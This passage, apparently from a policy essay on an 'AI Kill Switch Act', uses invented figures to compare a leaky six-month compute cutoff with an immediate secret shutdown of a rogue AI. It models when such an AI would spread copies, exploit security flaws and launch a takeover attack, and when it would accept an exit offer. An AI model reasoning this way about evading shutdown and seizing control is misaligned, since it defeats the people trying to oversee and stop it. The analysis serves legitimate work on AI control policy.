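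The policy analyst Adam Thierer, a critic of the bill, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately in a real emergency, and that companies may do only the legal minimum. The fines would at least discourage refusal, because a company at the revenue threshold earns about 1.4 million dollars a day from its system, and defying an emergency order could cost it 20 million a day. But if a company does not know where its AI is running, a fine cannot make it shut the system down faster. The British exercises address this problem better than anything else in the three proposals, because operators would learn in advance how long a shutdown takes.

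### A leaky six-month cutoff and an immediate one

Suppose people discover a rogue AI and plan to take away its machines over six months. Some suppliers keep selling to it, and it uses the first weeks to spread copies and find security flaws. As in the earlier example, victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat is worth 0, and fighting subtracts 20. If it yields, it expects to be deleted, which is also worth 0. The numbers are invented.

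| Months since the start | Machines it still has | Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 10 |
| 1 | 85% | 34% | 14 |
| 2 | 70% | 36% | 16 |
| 3 | 55% | 32% | 12 |
| 4 | 40% | 24% | 4 |
| 6 | 10% | 5% | −15 |

The AI does best by attacking after two months, when its preparations have helped it more than the lost machines have hurt it. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance each month that people would suddenly cut off all its remaining machines, it would attack at once, because that would be worth 10, while waiting one month would be worth 9.8 and waiting two months 7.8.

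Using the earlier figures of 100 for a successful takeover and 5 for a failed early attack, the expected harm to people from an attack in the second month is 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 5, or 39.2. This assumes that a failed attack ends the threat, which favors the slow plan.

The alternative is to prepare in secret and switch off every known machine within an hour. Suppose the disruption causes harm of 2. If people reach every copy, there is no further harm. If they miss one, that copy hides, grows and later attacks, causing expected harm of 68, the earlier figure for a late attack.

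| Chance of reaching every copy | Expected harm if nobody finds the survivors | Expected harm if people find them half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 22.4 | 12.2 |
| 45% | 39.4 | 20.7 |
| 20% | 56.4 | 29.2 |

If nobody can find surviving copies, the immediate cutoff is better when it has more than about a 45 per cent chance of reaching every copy. If people can find surviving copies half the time, it is better whatever that chance is. Secrecy matters less than it might seem. Suppose the AI had a 50 per cent chance of learning the plan and launching an attack first, and the attack had a 30 per cent chance of success. A cutoff with a 90 per cent chance of reaching every copy would still cause expected harm of only about 21.

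When coverage is poor, a believable exit could make the slow plan the better one. The AI would accept an offer if its value, multiplied by the AI's estimate of the chance that people would keep their word, was more than 16, the value of its best attack. That chance would have to be above 40 per cent for an offer worth 40, and above 80 per cent for an offer worth 20. People would still have to check that the AI had not used the time to hide copies.

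A state with full oil tanks would rarely face an immediate shortage, because its stocks would run down slowly even after a sudden cutoff. Leaks in the embargo would not change its decision much. In the earlier example, if smuggling kept the state's later chance of victory at 36 per cent instead of 25, the state would attack when it put the chance of relief below 9 per cent instead of 11. Against such a state, the sender would gain more from improving its offer than from policing the embargo more strictly.
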